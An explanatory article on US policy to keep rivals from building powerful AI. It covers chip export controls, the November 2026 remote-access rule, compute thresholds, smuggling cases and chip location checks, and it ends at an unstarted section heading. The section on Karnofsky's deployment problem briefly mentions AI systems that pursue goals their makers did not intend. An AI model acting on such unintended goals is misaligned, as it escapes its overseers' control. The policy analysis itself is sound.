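# Stopping Rivals from Building Powerful AI: Export Restrictions, Security Rules and Testing Mandates

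## What it means to stop a rival from building powerful AI

A country whose companies have the most capable AI systems can try to keep other countries from building equally powerful ones. It can refuse to sell them the specialized chips needed to develop AI, guard its own models and research against theft, and make developers pass safety tests before they train, sell or release a system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American politicians, companies and researchers still disagree about how far the policy should go. Some supporters want to preserve a military and economic advantage. Others fear that a careless developer anywhere could build a system nobody can control, and want to hold such developers back until safety methods catch up.

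The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable AI systems and which controls, alone or with allies, inputs that others need. A rival is any state or foreign developer that the leading state wants to keep from a given AI capability. It need not be an enemy. In late 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of officials, executives and academics about American AI exports. It described one camp that would limit the most advanced technology to a small group of close allies, excluding India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as China.

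There is no agreed threshold for calling AI powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other governments, uses the word only for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several American companies openly aim to build such systems. A state may also worry about a narrower capability, such as breaking into computer networks.

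### How developers make a frontier model, and what a state can withhold

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists algorithms, data and compute as the three inputs to developing one. Compute is processing power, and it comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. The algorithm describes a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which start with no useful values. The chips run the data (text, code and images) through the network, measure the error in its predictions, and shift each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a long run on many thousands of chips, the network predicts well. The adjusted numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Further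 training on examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers turns the predictor into a system that follows instructions. The developer then needs chips again to run the model on customers' requests.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how larger amounts of data and compute have steadily improved AI performance for at least a decade. Whoever controls compute can therefore influence the whole process. The other two inputs, software and data, are harder to control. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that anyone can copy, share or steal them with relative ease, and that regulating software could raise constitutional objections in the United States because software resembles speech. The supply chain for AI, by contrast, has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a government can regulate all of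 them. The Carnegie Endowment judged in late 2024 that China could not produce enough leading-edge chips for its own purposes, though it warned that this might change.

Chips are therefore the obvious thing to withhold. But a developer that cannot import them may still rent them over a network from a data center in another country, which is called remote access. Preventing this takes a separate rule, which the US government issued in November 2026. It bars advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

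A rival that obtains a model's weights doesn't have to train the model and needs only enough chips to run it. The rival may steal the weights, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. Research knowledge includes unpublished methods for designing the network, selecting data and keeping a long training run stable. It spreads through papers, conversations and employees who change jobs. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another model to acquire some of that model's abilities, a technique called distillation. An ordinary customer account may be enough to collect the outputs. A leading state that wants to withhold outputs must ensure that its companies know who their customers are and notice when one of them is collecting outputs to train a model.

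A foreign developer that cannot sell in the leading state's market loses customers and revenue, but it keeps its chips, data, staff and model weights.

### Denial, deterrence, agreed limits and self-restraint

Denial means preventing a rival from gaining a capability by withholding what it needs, whether or not the rival agrees, so the policy has to work even on a rival that rejects it and spends freely to get around it. This definition excludes a rule that costs a rival money but leaves its models as good as before. It also excludes a cyberattack that wrecks a rival's data center, even if the attacker has the same aim, because the attack destroys resources rather than withholding them.

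Deterrence leaves a rival able to act but threatens to punish it for doing so. When a leading state secures its developers' computers against the theft of model weights, it is using denial, because a thief who can't get in has no weights to run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, proposes adding a deterrent. The United States would commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if another state stole weights or attacked AI infrastructure. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide officials, while a shorter and deliberately less specific public statement would aim to influence adversaries' decisions. The threat fails if the other government doesn't believe it or thinks the gain outweighs the punishment.

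*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI development under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance. It treats nonproliferation separately and directs it at rogue actors, so its framework does not rely on denial to manage other great powers. Denial and mutual deterrence also differ in whom they slow. An earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), observes that a state in a race wants to slow its adversary, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. It also considers it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently rather than delay the most advanced systems for a while.

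Agreed limits bind a rival because it has accepted them, usually in return for something, and they normally require a way to check compliance. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider several forms that might work for states' military sectors:

- a non-proliferation regime joined to norms about how those who have the technology may use it
- caps or verified restrictions on development, with intrusive monitoring in every country
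- an international monopoly, in which a single organization controls the most advanced AI

They add de facto hegemony, in which one actor's lead keeps growing or becomes permanent. Hegemony is the only outcome that needs nobody's agreement, and a leading state that completely succeeded in stopping its rivals from building powerful AI would achieve it.

Treaties between great powers have a poor record. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, and they note that great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those that regional powers accept for nuclear technology. This makes denial attractive, since it does not require the rival's agreement. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows which kinds of denial can succeed with a technology that billions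 of people use and that ordinary devices can run.

Some proposals combine denial with agreed limits by withholding technology from countries that refuse to accept certain rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several frameworks that borrow non-proliferation and the control of key inputs from nuclear policy, including "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that relies partly on restricting hardware. The Carnegie Endowment reports that O'Keefe and Lennart Heim would use export licenses to spread safety and security rules. A country that wanted American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft and require data centers to identify their customers.

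Self-restraint is a limit that the leading state places on its own developers or agencies. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers such limits as a way to reassure adversaries who might otherwise start a preventive conflict before the United States becomes the only state with powerful AI. One of its ideas is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. Denying rivals powerful AI undermines this reassurance, because the more it succeeds, the closer the leading state comes to being the only one with powerful AI, which is what its rivals fear.

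### Stopping, delaying and staying ahead

People who favor denial often speak of "stopping" China or "winning" without saying which of three aims they mean. Let *L* be the date when the leading state reaches a given capability and *R* the date when the rival does. Stopping the capability altogether means ensuring that *R* never comes. Delaying it means making *R* later than it would otherwise have been. Keeping a lead means holding *R* − *L*, the time the rival takes to match the leading state's best models, above some margin.

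Delaying a rival does not always lengthen the lead. Suppose a rival would reach some capability 12 months after the leading state. Export controls set the rival back by 8 months, and the leading state spends an additional 10 months testing its own system. The lead is then 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 months. The controls have delayed the rival as intended, but the lead has shrunk and the rival has not been stopped. A leading state can also lengthen its lead without denying anyone anything, by reaching the capability sooner (an earlier *L*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, mentioned both methods in August 2026 when he wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", though only slowing rivals can be denial. Rendall and colleagues quote him as part of a spreading American belief that a race is under way.

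Which aim makes sense depends on the danger people fear. If a badly designed system could endanger everyone wherever it was built, delaying a rival by a year helps only if somebody uses that year to find a remedy. If the fear is a shift in military power, keeping a lead may be enough. The Carnegie Endowment found that advocates of controls consider preserving lead time more than sufficient reason for them, while critics accept that controls can delay rivals but ask what the delay is for. Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the pace of AI. If breakthroughs suddenly open a gap in power, even a short delay may matter a great deal. If AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, who gets an innovation first matters less than who uses it most widely.

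### Karnofsky's deployment problem

The safety argument for holding others back took shape in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a long scenario analysis and then a shorter essay based on it, *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He asked what a developer should do when it may be about to build extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI, which he called the deployment problem. A developer that rushes may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, someone less careful may cause one first. He compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners.

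Karnofsky divides those racing to develop AI into cautious actors, who take very seriously the danger that an AI system will develop goals its makers did not intend, and incautious actors, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together will be able to stop the others from deploying such misaligned systems, or stop the systems from doing catastrophic damage. They will probably need powerful AI of their own for this, because if they give up development entirely, the incautious actors are likely to end up with the stronger systems. The cautious actors must therefore stay ahead while moving slowly enough to avoid deploying misaligned systems themselves.

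The longer analysis imagines a company, Magma, and an international AI agency, IAIA. Magma could build transformative AI within a year, and it has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It faces action risk, the chance that its own system turns out misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the chance that someone else's system does so because Magma held back.

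Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases, though he expects the boundaries to be fuzzy. In the first, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned (pursuing the goals its makers intend). Magma works on alignment, protects its weights and seeks deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race, while IAIA monitors developers and presses them to be careful. Both share safety findings widely but withhold anything that would speed up an incautious developer. The second phase begins once Magma has a safe and powerful system but others may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma's AI can then help patch security holes, detect misaligned systems and enforce agreements, and Magma might offer some products only to states that comply with a wider regulatory regime. In the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere, and the main danger is what people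 do with AI that works as they intend.

Guarding weights, holding back research and refusing products to states outside the regime are all forms of denial. If they fail, and Magma or IAIA concludes that dangerous systems are about to spread anyway, Karnofsky allows, as a last resort, for governments to suppress AI projects around the world, if necessary through cyberattacks or threats of military intervention. He is wary of this option because a government asked to do this might decide to build the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do. He also considers whether Magma should ever risk deploying a system it does not fully trust in order to stop others. He sets a high bar for this, because any actor is likely to be biased toward thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

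A state that uses this reasoning for its own advantage is proposing something different from what Karnofsky proposes. He assumes that Magma and IAIA are both good actors and see each other that way, an assumption he admits is rosy. IAIA might be a private nonprofit or a treaty-based agency. He sorts developers by how careful they are, whereas an export rule sorts them by country, so a reckless domestic company can get chips that a careful foreign one cannot. His stated goal is safe, broadly available AI in a world whose governments stay mostly as they are. He does mention that the United States might act against dangerous AI projects much as it acts against foreign nuclear programs, but he means projects that use huge amounts of compute and have volunteered nothing about their safety practices.

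*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a comparison from December 2024, supports this reading. It lists Karnofsky as a supporter of Cooperative Development, in which national and international rules secure an advantage for trustworthy developers. Denial by one state for its own benefit is closer to Strategic Advantage, in which the United States or a coalition of allies accelerates its AI work and tries to establish a dominant position. According to the comparison, this strategy is more viable when transformative AI is only a few years away and cooperation looks unlikely, but it also carries the most intrinsic risk and makes a later return to cooperation difficult. The third strategy, a Global Moratorium, would slow frontier development everywhere, including in the leading state. Since a moratorium may also rely on export controls, a government's use of them does not show which strategy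 it is following.

### Three borderline cases

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200, an older-generation processor, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had previously presumed it would refuse licenses for such sales, began reviewing applications case by case. One condition, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), capped shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity that went to customers in the United States. By May the department had approved 272,000 older-generation processors for four Chinese companies, according to licensing data reported in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

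The policy supplies second-best chips but withholds newer ones and any quantity above the ceiling, so it is partial denial. It fits only one of the three aims comfortably. A ceiling set as a share of American purchases suits a state that wants to stay ahead, but it does little for one that wants to stop a capability altogether, because a developer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, defended the policy with a different emphasis, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

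It also matters who withholds the chips. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, had not let them into mainland China. Nvidia had stopped shipping more without explaining why. The Chinese government chose to keep the waiting chips out, so counting them as a success of American denial would be a mistake.

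Barring a rival's models from the leading state's market does not meet the definition of denial, because the rival can still train the same models. The leading state may have good reasons for the ban, such as fear of espionage. The ban could in principle become denial if a foreign developer depended so heavily on sales in the leading state that it could no longer pay for its next training run. A developer with a large home market or state funding is not in that position. A sales ban is also less effective against open-weight models, since users can download the weights without buying anything.

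The last case is a law that requires only domestic developers to test their models. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill of this kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A testing mandate is a legal duty to have a model examined for dangerous capabilities or adequate safeguards before a stated step such as release. When it applies only at home, it is self-restraint, because it withholds nothing from a rival and shortens the lead if the tests delay development. A domestic rule that stops a company from releasing a model's weights is an exception, because it also keeps them from foreign developers. Members of Congress have proposed to prohibit American companies from releasing open-weight models, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the sponsors wanted to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Their bills are a form of denial even though they would bind only Americans.

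## Restricting chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to restrict than software or data because they are physical objects. A thousand advanced chips fill dozens of server racks and draw more than a megawatt of power. Somebody has to ship them, and inspectors can count them. Chips are also easier to restrict because very few companies can make them. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

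Several of these companies are not American, so a rule that applied only to sellers in the United States would leave large gaps. The US government therefore claims authority over many goods that foreigners make abroad and sell to other foreigners.

### How an American rule reaches a foreign seller

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover American goods anywhere in the world, anything that leaves the United States, and foreign products with more than a set share of American content. That share is usually 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

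Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product that contains nothing American and never enters the United States, as long as the design, the design software or the machine that made it came from there. For example, if TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan with American software and machines, a distributor in Singapore needs a license from the US government to sell it to a buyer in Shanghai. If the distributor sells without one, it risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its own access to American goods.

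BIS decides which chips need a license by their performance. Entry 3A090 on its control list covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that many developers have used for training, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The calculation gives the same result for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

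The Entity List names buyers instead of goods. A company on it cannot obtain US-controlled goods without a license, which BIS usually refuses. But a listed company may be able to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* gives the example of Inspur, China's largest server maker. The US restricted the parent company in 2023 and added six subsidiaries in 2025, including some that had helped it avoid the earlier restrictions. Later that year, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. According to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS suspended this rule in November 2025 as part of trade negotiations with China.

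A country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make its own, so the United States also restricts the machines and components needed to make them. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip, and it told exporters to presume that all such equipment contains one. Mondaq concluded that the new rules affected nearly every chipmaking machine in the world. Exporters now need a license to sell some types of equipment to any buyer in China. For most other types, they need one only when the buyer is a named factory that BIS links to advanced chips. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

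BIS can also act by letter, without publishing a rule. In April 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to American suppliers to restrict shipments to Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that Hua Hong may take over some production of advanced AI chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei. FDD says it was unclear how many suppliers had received letters or which factories the letters covered. Foreign-owned factories in China have also lost export privileges. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) lists plants of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix whose suppliers have needed licenses since the end of 2025 for goods they used to ship without them.

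### From the first controls to licensed sales

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had recently described the thinking behind them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes him as saying that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

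The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but similar processing power. A year later BIS dropped the connection test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes its replacement, performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip. This measure makes it harder to get around the limit by selling many small chips instead of a few large ones. The 2023 rule also extended license requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments to China through third countries. It restricted sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

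In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, received national limits on the total TPP they could import. A company from one of these countries could obtain more than six times its country's general allowance if BIS approved its security and business ties. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

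It then loosened the controls on China itself by opening the way to licensed H200 sales. The notice for the January 2026 change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also covers AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. An applicant who wants case-by-case review has to meet these conditions:

- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
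- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Shipments of that chip to China and Macau stay within the cap of 50% of American shipments.
- The buyer screens its own customers, prevents unauthorized remote access and secures its site.
- The applicant lists remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.
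- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The performance limits closely fit the two chips named in the notice. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above the limit.

The volume cap is easier to enforce than the customer checks. The exporter has to report its American shipments, and BIS can compare them with its license records. Checking who uses the chips after delivery depends largely on the data center in China, which American officials have little chance to inspect. The change applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license if a Chinese company wants the same chips for its data center in Malaysia.

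Using its new discretion, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 of them. None had shipped by then. *The New York Times* found about two dozen approved buyers and server assemblers, some with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

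### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

These rules limited purchases, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether that included a data center abroad that sold computing time to such an entity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the top importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve China. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 interview *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a leading customer of several American cloud companies.

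After the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some sellers may also have thought that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, such as one in Malaysia, could buy chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance stating that it could not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement of November 2023 had remained in force and applies wherever the company operates. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese developers may have used such subsidiaries to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The guidance largely did not affect rentals, and it did not require existing data centers to stop operating.

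### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rentals in an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one took effect on November 19, the day the Federal Register published it (The Legal 500, *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). Sources differ on when it was issued, partly because BIS released the text before its official publication. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives November 15, most other law firms give November 16, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives November 19.

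Its central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A supplier that wants to ship servers with Nvidia chips to a data center in Norway, for example, must first find out who rents computing power there and who owns or controls those customers. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

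The supplier counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability, so it can't escape the rule by not asking. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule to presume that the supplier knows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. On either reading, the supplier should not ship until it has an answer.

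An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together the chips at separate sites that are networked to work as a single pool. The rule also covers intermediaries, so if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power counts as going to the Chinese company.

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for local customers and signs a large Chinese client two years later, it needs authorization at that point, even though the chips have not moved. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn buyers of this obligation. Data centers that already served such clients above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

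BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will weigh or what happens to a data center that applies in time but receives no license within the 90 days. Both gaps leave officials considerable room to be strict or lenient.

An exemption covers computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks videos or suggests products. Anyone relying on it must file a report with BIS, and systems that include generative models do not qualify. The exemption lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep some of their foreign operations. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if someone checks what the customer runs.

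A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipments to these five countries now need a license unless the buyer or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the monthly reports list the parties, products, quantities and TPP. American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without applying for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates, where BIS presumes it will approve licenses and doesn't require them for certain preapproved companies.

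The rule also tightens checks at chip factories. Without such checks, a foreign company could design a powerful AI chip, describe it as something harmless and order it from TSMC for a Chinese client. Manufacturers already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. They now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption for designers in the countries of concern, and they need a license to hand over a restricted chip whose designer BIS has neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

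The rule's legal basis could be challenged. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale observes that BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. But in the preamble to the November rule, BIS claims that its 2023 controls already covered exports when a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that understood the old rule more narrowly to report themselves. A company that had followed the earlier advice could reasonably object that BIS had changed its position.

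### How much training fits under 12 million TPP

The threshold can be converted into chips by dividing it by the TPP of an H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is close to the roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips that TechCrunch calculated, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With the B200, the number falls to about 330. The limit on computing power stays the same, so switching to newer chips doesn't allow a data center more computing power under the rule.

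To find out what a developer could train, assume that it rents 760 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Chips never reach their peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is a realistic rate for a well-run project, the total is:

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A common estimate of the number of operations used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model it released in December 2024. That comes to 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A data center just below the threshold could perform them in a little over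 four months. Based on DeepSeek's own count of about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, the training would take that data center five months.

The same data center would need four years to train a larger model, such as the biggest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Meta reported that this model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training on 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times.

The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign data center without a license. It still allows useful work, such as adapting an existing model, testing new methods on a small scale or running a finished model for customers. A company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would help little with a single large training run, which needs fast connections between chips. Connecting the sites would probably make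 them count as linked data centers. Running a finished model is easier to split across sites because each can hold its own copy.

Licensing decisions matter far more than the exact threshold. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent would provide about 200 times the computing power that the new rule lets a foreign data center rent to Chinese companies without a license. If BIS approved large rentals as readily as it approved those sales, section 744.24 would add paperwork but do little to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power.

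### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Some chips reach China without a license. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers rely on court cases, market listings and interviews with traders. Even the median would be enough for many training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3 if the buyers gathered the chips in one place, but it is less than a sixth of the number the Commerce Department had approved for sale by May 2026.

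In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries had allegedly installed the chips in data centers outside China, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China in parts. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched, but that it would pursue any tip. The allegation does not concern DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company said it trained on H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until the rules changed in October 2023.

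The largest public case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became a major Nvidia customer. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. They have not proved the allegation, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia added Megaspeed to its own list of customers it would not supply. BIS agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed one of its executives around the same time. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, so other suppliers received no public warning. According to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice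 Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The matter became a political crisis in the autumn of 2026, after reports that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence and that she had been in a relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China called the spying accusation groundless. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the company's board on his behalf.

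The affair exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the failure to list Megaspeed, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Bessent said that other departments had been pushing for the listing but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Trump defended Lutnick, saying that he was being careful not to upset China. BIS announced that the remote-access rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. Officials who decide on export controls may also be trying to protect a trade agreement or a large company's sales. In this case they disagreed for more than a year about a firm that Nvidia had already stopped supplying.

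On November 23, almost a year and a half after Nvidia's own decision, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would work, because it omitted a footnote that normally extends such a ban to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing rules for advanced chips already apply abroad and that exporting such chips to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever they were made. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips supports BIS's position.

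### Checking where a chip is

An exporter usually knows where it sent a chip but not where the chip is a year later. BIS can send officials to check, but it has few of them, and some governments do not cooperate. Location verification would use the chip itself to provide some evidence of where it is.

In one common design for checking a chip's location, the chip holds a secret digital key that its owner cannot easily copy. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and a round trip by cable takes at least 26 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server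 in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Hong Kong.

An owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Slow replies are weak evidence, since an ordinary network fault can cause them. If a chip stops responding, investigators have a reason to visit, though the chip may only be broken or switched off. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another device, and it works only on chips whose hardware and software support it.

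Location tests also do not identify who is renting a chip or what program it is running. A server in Singapore can pass every test while a company in Beijing rents it to train a model. The tests can help detect smuggling, but enforcing the remote-access rule still depends on checks of customers and their owners. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

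### Chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported advanced chips and require companies to report signs of diversion. Neither it nor the Remote Access Security Act had become law by the start of December 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate had not passed it, so BIS issued its November rule without the clearer authority the act would have provided.

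Supporters were trying to attach several chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense law that Congress almost always passes. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised text that drew on the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Unlike the November rule, a permanent ban in law would bind a president who wanted to trade chip exports for something else.

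House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported including chip restrictions in the final defense bill, and OpenAI and other leading developers backed the effort. Negotiators had not settled the text as of December 1. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip sales.

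## Protecting model weights, research and model outputs

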